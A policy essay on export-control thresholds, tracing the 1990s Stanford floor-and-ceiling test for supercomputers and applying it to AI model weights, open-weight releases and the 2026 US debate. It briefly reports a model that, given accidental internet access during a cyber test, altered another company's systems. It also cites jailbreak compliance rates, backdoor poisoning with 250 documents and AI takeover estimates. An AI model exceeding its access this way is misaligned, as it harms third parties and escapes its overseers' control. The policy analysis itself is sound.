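Before the 1996 change, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), set out three conditions for a sensible threshold. Some task that matters to national security must require a powerful computer. A country that worries the United States must have the scientists and the military capacity to carry out that task. Finally, governments must be able to keep such computers from that country.

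The conditions imply a floor and a ceiling for the threshold. The floor is the power of the strongest computer that governments cannot control, either because manufacturers sell too many through too many dealers or because the other country can build its own. A threshold below the floor makes companies lose sales and time without stopping determined buyers. The ceiling is the computing power needed for the least demanding dangerous task that requires more than the floor. If the threshold is above the ceiling, the other country can legally buy a computer powerful enough for that task.

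Any threshold between the floor and the ceiling passes the test. A cautious government would set it near the floor and control everything it can. A government that cares more about exports could set it just below the ceiling without losing any security as far as the known tasks are concerned.

To find the ceiling, Goodman and colleagues asked people who did military computing to name the smallest machine that could do their work, then looked up its rating. One group of weapons research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another group, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. The study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 in mid-1995, so a threshold could be set between the floor and the ceiling.

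The floor, set by computers too widely available to control, rises as chips improve and get cheaper. The ceiling for any particular task tends to fall, because better software does the same work with fewer calculations. Goodman and colleagues drew each task as a stalactite, with the line for uncontrollable computers rising towards its tip. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer. By about 2001, mass-produced Pentium multiprocessors had roughly four times that power, according to figures that McLoughlin and Fergusson cite. Stealth fighter design was no less important to national security, but export controls on computers could no longer do much to keep other countries from doing it.

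A government can keep a useful threshold only if new dangerous tasks appear that need more computing than anyone can easily buy. It can then give up on controlling the old tasks and raise the threshold to control the new ones.

### When the floor passed the ceiling

Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. By their figures, it would pass the computing power needed for the first group of tasks within about two years and for the second by 2000, after which no threshold could satisfy the test for either group. They suspected that by the end of the decade most military uses of supercomputers would be possible on machines whose export could not be controlled, and they recommended reviewing both levels at least once a year.

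These estimates were rough because the team had only about three months and good data on what military programs needed often didn't exist. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), a follow-up study, reexamined whether the three conditions still held. GAO reported in 2000 that Goodman, Wolcott and Homer thought neither they nor the government knew enough to say which countries could make productive use of such computers.

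In 1996 the government set the limit for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the range the first study had found. Annual export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, GAO's 1998 review of the change. The limit announced in July 1999, 12,300 MTOPS, was above the starting point of both groups of tasks.

By then the floor had also risen much further than the study forecast. Engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that work on one problem, and in May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO included a photograph of one at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

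The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS therefore failed the Stanford test. It was too high to keep computers from buyers who wanted them for the tasks identified in 1995, and too low to enforce against anyone who could link smaller machines. GAO called the whole system ineffective and quoted a warning from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

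But clusters were not perfect substitutes. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was much easier to build than to run, because its operators had to do by hand many things that a supercomputer's software did automatically. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 also concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. So the floor was not the same for everybody, and the controls still somewhat hindered countries without skilled operators. Goodman and colleagues had argued that national security gains something when an adversary has to spend more time and money to get the same result.

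### Deciding what counts as widely available

In a law for fiscal year 1998, Congress required the president to justify each increase by reporting on whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the newly decontrolled computers would have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the reports focused on availability and said much less about military uses. Neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", so officials had considerable freedom to decide when the floor had risen.

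The limit on computer exports rose to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, after an industry group asked for an increase the previous August. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would run at about that speed, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was doing so. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to.

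Defense Department officials told GAO that industry representatives had assured them the market would be flooded with such computers. The Commerce Department insisted that its review was thorough but gave GAO no documents of the market analysis it said it had done. The government had thus raised its threshold to a level of computing power that was not yet widely available, relying on a forecast from companies that wanted to sell the computers. According to GAO, this gave countries such as China access to machines they had found difficult to build themselves.

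Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute, recommended that the government stop using MTOPS to measure computer performance. MTOPS left out the speed of a computer's memory and of the connections between its processors, and it didn't work for clusters. Supporters answered that an imperfect measure was better than none. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on supercomputers altogether, but that the law required him to keep them.

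In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which governments coordinate export controls, replaced its measure of computer speed with one called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on long, precise numbers, in trillions per second. The new measure better reflected what makes a modern supercomputer useful to scientists, but it was still a measure of speed and did not identify the military tasks that officials were trying to prevent.

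### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Stanford test can also be applied to AI models. The floor is the strongest model anyone can download, and the ceiling is the ability required for a dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled technologies, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that open-weight models were not controlled. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open one.

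*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's reason for exempting published weights, which was that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for a different decision later. The rule had a lower threshold for control, but BIS set no level of danger at which the exemption would end.

Within those limits, the rule was strict. In the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS claimed authority over covered weights produced abroad if the data centre that produced them used controlled advanced chips, and over fine-tuned versions too. Developers could send weights without a licence to companies based in a short list of favoured countries, but they had to meet security standards for data centres outside those countries, including keeping the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave them. Selling access to a model through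 a programming interface remained unrestricted.

The security standards ended with a provision that nothing in them should prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore publish a model's weights but needed a licence to send the same weights privately to one customer in a country such as Brazil. China's October 2026 draft similarly treats publication and private transfer differently.

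An example with invented scores shows how the floor would have moved. Suppose that three closed American models, all trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, score 90, 78 and 70 on a test of general ability, and the strongest open model scores 65. All three closed models are controlled. A foreign laboratory then publishes the weights of a model that scores 80. The American models at 78 and 70 are weaker than this open model, so the entry no longer covers them, and their owners no longer need a licence under it or have to meet its security standards for storing the weights. Only the model at 90 remains controlled, although none of the three has changed and no American official has reviewed the foreign release.

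A similar release happened in July 2026, after the rule had ended. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model, and that independent measures put it within one generation of the American frontier. Under the rule, K3's release would have lifted controls on every closed American model weaker than K3 if officials had compared models by capability, but on none if they had compared training compute. Even the largest Chinese training runs were well below the compute level at which American models came under control.

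Neither comparison is satisfactory. A compute comparison would keep restricting American models that were worse than a model anyone could download. A capability comparison would avoid that, but it would let a foreign company decide when American controls end.

There is still a good argument for the floor. Stealing a closed model matters little once a better one is freely available, an assumption also found in the EU's Code of Practice, and a licence requirement would mainly hurt the closed model's owner. The argument fails when a closed model is better than any open one at a particular dangerous task. The Stanford test would have caught such a case because it starts with the tasks.

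The floor also rises more abruptly for weights than it did for computers. Goodman and colleagues allowed up to two years for a new computer to reach a mature market, and every buyer had to pay for a physical machine. Governments could sometimes get those machines back, which they cannot do with published weights. In 1997 China returned a Sun computer that had reached a military research institute without a licence, and Russia agreed, after two years of talks, to move 16 IBM computers out of a nuclear weapons laboratory.

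The AI Diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the agency also promised a replacement.

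### Whether export law can reach published weights

The government returned to controlling models in June 2026, this time without a threshold. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two named models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself, rather than the underlying chips, as a controlled item. The government later removed the controls. Z.ai and Moonshot released strong open models at almost the same time.

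The order raised the legal question of whether letting foreigners use a closed model counts as exporting it. American law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, using a hosted model probably does not qualify as a release. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Its usual example of a release is sharing something like source code.

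On that reading, export law covers weights more clearly than any other part of an AI system, because a company that sends them abroad hands over the technology itself. But the regulations exclude "published" information. Lawfare explains in a discussion of biological data that information must meet specific criteria to qualify, including being generally available to the public, and that a company's proprietary data generally doesn't. Weights on Hugging Face would appear to meet the public availability condition, but weights on a company's private servers would not.

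The exclusion for published information does not clearly settle whether the government may stop a developer from publishing weights for the first time. BIS avoided the question in 2025 by exempting open weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they release them. The government's options before publication therefore matter much more than those it has afterwards.

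An order not to publish would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that courts treat computer code as expression, so a rule blocking its publication in advance would have to pass the most demanding constitutional test. Several organisations made similar arguments to the government in 2024, some of them citing *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s case about the export of encryption software. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

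The comparison with encryption software is imperfect, because programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. But researchers do study weights, so a government that banned their publication would restrict what scientists can share. A narrow rule, based on evidence that a particular model helps people make weapons, would probably be easier to defend than one that covered every model above a certain size.

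Even a favourable ruling would give the government power mainly over American developers. The 2025 rule also claimed jurisdiction over weights trained abroad on controlled chips, but it would have exempted a Chinese laboratory that published its weights while requiring a licence from one that sold them privately. The rule could hardly have slowed the rise of the floor, since only published weights raise it.

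### The decision to monitor

The exemption followed a government decision from six months earlier. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. The report covered dual-use foundation models, which are general models powerful enough to pose serious risks. At the time, the government partly defined these models as having at least 10 billion parameters.

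*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of an NTIA report, weighs three approaches. The government could restrict publication through bans, export controls or mandatory staged releases. It could monitor the risks and build the ability to respond. Or it could leave developers alone, and perhaps subsidise open models. NTIA chose to monitor the risks without restricting publication for the time being.

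The case for restriction was that it could make it harder for attackers to adapt models for harm, particularly models trained on biological data, and could deny hostile countries a free starting point for their own models. But NTIA had little evidence of how large these effects would be. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the agency that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a general model trained on, for example, virology literature would help someone develop a biological weapon.

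NTIA warned that restriction might drive investment and talent to more permissive countries and would hurt safety research. A threshold could also miss important harms, since people were already making sexual images of children with open image models well below 10 billion parameters. And the risks would persist despite US restrictions if other countries that could build strong models didn't restrict them too.

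As part of this monitoring, NTIA recommended that the government define which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and make the results public as far as possible. The results would have given officials early warning and shown them which dangerous tasks the newest open models could help with, which is close to the Stanford test's ceiling. NTIA admitted that this would be expensive, because the government would need its own experts and secure places to keep sensitive findings.

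The government has since built a review process for frontier models. Forkast reports that the federal framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The administration has signalled that the exclusion could change as the technology advances, but for now federal reviewers examine closed models and not open-weight ones, which nobody can recall once they are released.

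Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open-weight models in the review and banning those that fail. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread globally within minutes, so an American ban would only stop legitimate companies and researchers. That is a strong objection to banning a foreign model after its release, but a much weaker one to testing an American model before its developer uploads it, as NTIA recommended in 2024.

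## The American dispute after Kimi K3 and the proposals that spare weaker models

American law on open-weight releases was unsettled when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the Chinese model approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Between the announcement and the release of the weights eleven days later, the Trump administration threatened sanctions, and more than 200 companies signed a letter defending open weights, which Anthropic declined to sign.

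### Sanctions talk and an industry letter

On 20 July Axios reported that the administration might ban cutting-edge Chinese models, according to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. Axios also reported that the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models the previous summer, but that officials blocked them for fear of stifling innovation.

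The White House also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that the company had built a system to distill American models on a large scale without detection and had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips (Singh, *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*). Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* identifies the model Moonshot allegedly copied as Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions and add Moonshot to the Entity List, which generally bars companies from advanced American technology. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*,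 2026).

If the accusation is true, keeping weights private protects less than it seems to, because a rival can use a model's answers to rebuild part of its ability and then publish the result. But a penalty for illicit distillation would address theft rather than danger, since it would apply even to a weak model built that way and would not apply to a dangerous model developed without it.

American startups objected first. On 22 July a group of 179 told the administration that denying them foreign models would amount to a "tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed on 24 July. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Meta and Mistral also signed. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic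 unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American laboratories, as both wary of open models. OpenAI and Google held back at first but signed over the weekend.

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own or being locked in to one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms, but they do not say how much harm would justify a restriction. A company could therefore sign this letter and also pledge to withhold its most dangerous models. OpenAI was able to sign without changing its practice of keeping its strongest models closed.

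Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July, the day K3's weights went online. He denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and described two fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States and uses it for military superiority or repression. He thinks open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to an army. His lesser fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue aims of their own. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

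He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charges that the company merely wants to ban everything that makes open models good. The charge is partly fair for distillation, which helps make cheap models strong, but it is weaker against the testing requirement, which would also cover Anthropic's own models.

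### Does access help defenders more than attackers?

The letter's main safety argument is that attackers will use advanced AI in cyberattacks, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find and fix weaknesses. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that many outside researchers can examine an open model's behaviour and improve its safeguards. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fits this argument well, since closed models refused to help and an open one did the work.

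Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A strong enough model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the Covid vaccines.

Each side cites the field that supports its case. A software company that finds a flaw can send out a fix within days, while vaccines need trials and factories. But even in software, the defender's advantage depends on people installing the fix. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* summarises an article by Dario Marino about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites use. Marino argues that the companies most likely to be attacked also spend too little on defence, though AI may be the best tool for preparing fixes.

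Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* separates the cases differently. Campaigning for early restrictions uses up political capital, so it makes sense only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. A takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking with open models does not, since the first attacks would alert everyone. The weakness of this argument is that a warning comes after the weights responsible for it have been published. Governments could then stop the next release and strengthen their networks, which may be enough for hacking but probably not for an engineered virus.

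A single threshold for general ability therefore suits neither biology nor cyberattack. A rule could reasonably set a strict limit for biology and allow more skill in cyberattack, which also helps defenders. Amodei would settle such questions through rigorous testing before release.

### Where three proposals draw the line

Amodei's reply doesn't define "sufficiently capable" with a number or a named danger level. He would test models for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risk, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. He doesn't say who would run the tests or what would happen if a model failed. He welcomes industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks open models could pass because new training methods, such as a modular approach that Anthropic has studied with AE Studio, may make them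 safer.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, are more specific about who should judge models. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds from particular threat scenarios and publish their test methods. Experts in weapons and infrastructure would help write the tests. Özcan and colleagues suggest the British institute's "safety case" as a template, in which a developer states precise safety claims and supports them with evidence and argument.

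Under this scheme most models could remain open. Credentialed researchers could still download a model above the threshold if it had clear scientific value, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Alternatively, researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. The sandbox is safer because one leaked download would make the model public. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

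The Centre for Future Generations explains why it wants a common standard in its follow-up, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* It argues that a company's internal framework is "a moving target" without outside oversight, and that within weeks of a rival's tested model, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. But the institutes don't share a standard either. Özcan and colleagues describe the British institute as committed to frontier safety, Singapore's as more interested in particular applications, and the American institute's direction as uncertain.

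The third proposal would require releases instead of limiting them. The leading laboratories have asked for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking competition law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that laboratories using the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

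The releases would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the companies' secrets. Gupta and colleagues think some range of models meets these conditions, "even if it is narrow". The range resembles the space between the floor and the ceiling in the Stanford study of supercomputers. Its lower limit rises as Chinese laboratories release stronger models, while its upper limit stays at the level where models become dangerous. If a Chinese laboratory published a model above that level, no American release could be both competitive and safe. The companies would still have to release a model on schedule, and evaluators would be under pressure to approve one that they should fail.

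| | Threshold | Who judges | What stays free | Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | "Sufficiently capable", not defined further | Not named | Less capable models | Would have to take part for testing to work |
| Özcan and colleagues | Safety level set for particular threats | AI safety institutes | Most models | Covered only if governments align their standards |
| Manhattan Institute | A passed risk evaluation | Independent evaluators | Companies that don't use the safe harbour keep their present freedom | Not covered; the releases would compete with theirs |

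The Manhattan Institute's bargain depends on the companies needing protection from antitrust law, and antitrust officials doubt that they do. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supports a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring such work.

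The main official antitrust guidance, from 2014, covers companies that share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq cautions that it does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or the timing of releases. A pledge among rivals to withhold their strongest weights is roughly that kind of coordination, so the companies might need legal protection more for the pledge than for sharing threat information.

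### Do exemptions protect the incumbents?

David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) covers their exchange in August. Sacks compared a new regulator to the DMV, the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

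Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to cutting-edge models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but thought open models were only a partial remedy, since they need computing too. Kahn sides with him on the main point, that regulation need not concentrate an industry. He argues that licensing drivers and inspecting cars did not cause the concentration in the car industry, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules.

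These replies work better for a small startup than for a developer of strong open models. K3 worried American companies because it came close to their best products, so any sensible testing rule would cover it. An open model would also find such a rule harder to pass, because its developer cannot rely on filters and account bans. Exempting weaker models therefore leaves the most serious competitors facing the strictest test. That is justified if the danger is real, but it is also a reason not to let the companies with the most to gain commercially choose the tests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, believes many of the safety views are sincere but points out that cheaper alternatives leave OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable.

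A deadline for government testing can prevent the queues Sacks warns about, but it can also let developers release models before testing is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that makes evaluation by CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, compulsory before release. The developer may proceed if CAISI misses its deadline, and CAISI cannot block a release in any case. The institute concludes that the requirement is only as strong as the agency's staffing. It thinks government testers, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

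In August, by contrast, the White House left open models out of its testing framework. Tech Brew suggests one reason is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, which would make a safety review ineffective. But reviewers could test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Oktenli makes a better case for the exclusion in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*. He argues that weights in a library can do nothing by themselves, so the government should test systems that have access to passwords, browsers and live networks.

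Tech Policy Press responds with the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and the framework would not have covered that version once they were published. Oktenli is right that tools make a model dangerous, but people who download the weights can supply the tools themselves, and no reviewer will see which ones they connect.

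### The foreign-weights objection

Sacks also argued that China would not adopt the same constraints, so American rules would handicap only American companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) raises a similar concern, that American rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. Even if all three proposals had been American law in July 2026, they could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3 from China.

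Amodei's testing plan needs the Chinese government's participation. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm China too. In the meantime, he would rely on chip controls, which slow the training of models that American law can't otherwise reach.

The United States has done more to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing than to limit model releases. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. VOA reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, losing all such access could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Zhipu's next flagship model was already late. The rule might therefore delay K3's successor, but it sets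 no danger threshold for models, and Moonshot may still publish whatever it manages to train.

Washington has otherwise done little to Chinese developers. By November officials had not punished them and were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative with the price and performance that customers wanted. Its first recommendation was to build one.

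Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that strong American open models would improve the prospects for an agreement. If the United States proposed joint limits on open models without having any strong enough to be covered, China could see the proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. If both countries published strong models, they would give up comparable things under an agreement. He suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars, payable on delivery, to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The American models would also bring better safeguards to users abroad. However, two countries competing to publish the best open model may both find reasons to postpone an agreement.

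### Harm from models below the threshold

A threshold near the frontier misses harms that don't require a highly capable model, such as sexual images of children made with small image models. The Manhattan Institute lists several other kinds of problems. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. Planting a hidden weakness in a model can take only 250 poisoned documents in its training data.

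These harms do not depend on whether a model is among the strongest. Supporters of a frontier threshold can reply that they call for other remedies, such as criminal law for abusive images and security checks by companies before they use a model's code. Blocking publication is drastic and best kept for harms that are both very large and irreversible. I think these approaches are compatible as long as exempt models still get ordinary tests, but few do.

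Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four practices suited to models that anyone can modify. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

A harder version of the objection is that "weaker" only describes how a model ranks against others. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. An exemption for every model half a year behind the frontier would soon cover models that worried their makers when new. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, favours openness at the frontier itself and observes that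 the risks of models behind it are increasingly well understood. But understanding a risk doesn't remove it, and models behind the frontier may already have a dangerous level of ability with biological weapons.

### Greenblatt on the biological-weapons threshold

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered that case in mid-2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he asks whether people worried about AI should campaign against publishing models at that level. He put the chance that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it at perhaps 35%, if testers brought out its full ability.

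He estimates that open models at this level would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had the ability. Most of that comes from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic as lethal as Covid, which he says killed about 30 million people. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000 deaths, so his total must also depend on a higher probability or on rarer, worse outcomes, such as one attack inspiring others. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

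At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights would bring that much more economic benefit than offering the same model as a hosted service, so he would judge publication harmful on those grounds alone.

He nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms, because open models could help reduce a larger danger from AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models let researchers outside the companies retrain models freely and study their internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Twenty percent of about eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so publishing the models would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by one part in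 16,000.

An effect this small is easy to believe in but practically impossible to measure, and it could just as easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt notes that open models may also speed up general AI progress, which he considers probably bad. He would not think the deaths worth accepting if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks well. He adds that the benefits would shrink substantially if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. The vetted access that Özcan and colleagues propose would provide much of that, which would weaken his case for tolerating publication.

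He would not advocate publishing such models, and he would regard a company that did so as acting aggressively and unilaterally. But he would also not press companies to adopt a rule against publishing them, partly because a fight with supporters of open models is politically damaging. He does not accept that an early restriction is worth winning as a precedent. He would hold companies to promises they have already made, and criticise poor tests or quiet weakening of safety policies.

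Greenblatt's own threshold is higher. He thinks publication probably becomes harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons would probably cross it too, though he is less sure of this. He guessed that companies and governments would mostly not want to publish models that strong, so campaigners could spend their effort elsewhere. The argument depends heavily on that guess, because a single developer that disagreed could make such a model available to everyone.

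Below that level he favours cheaper defences. Filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by half or two thirds, although attackers could add it back. Companies that make DNA to order could screen requests and check their customers' identities far more carefully, which he thinks could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs. Screening works whichever laboratory published the model, including one in China, but he expects it to fall short once models can help with advanced weapons research.

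## What different thresholds would cost Mistral and the smaller Chinese labs

Unlike DNA screening, a release pledge works only if the developers able to publish a dangerous model accept it. How much each would give up depends on how far its models trail the frontier and how it earns money from publishing them.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually state the lag between open and closed models in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability, finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases. By this measure GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the best closed model was already well ahead of GPT-5.4 by then, so a lag of three or four months can coincide with a large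 gap in ability.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months and about 7 points. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before K2.6, scores 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after K2.6, scores 159.4. The margins of error for K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, since K2.6's runs from 148 to 159 and GPT-5.5 Pro's starts at 156.

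The lag on cyberattack skills is probably longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

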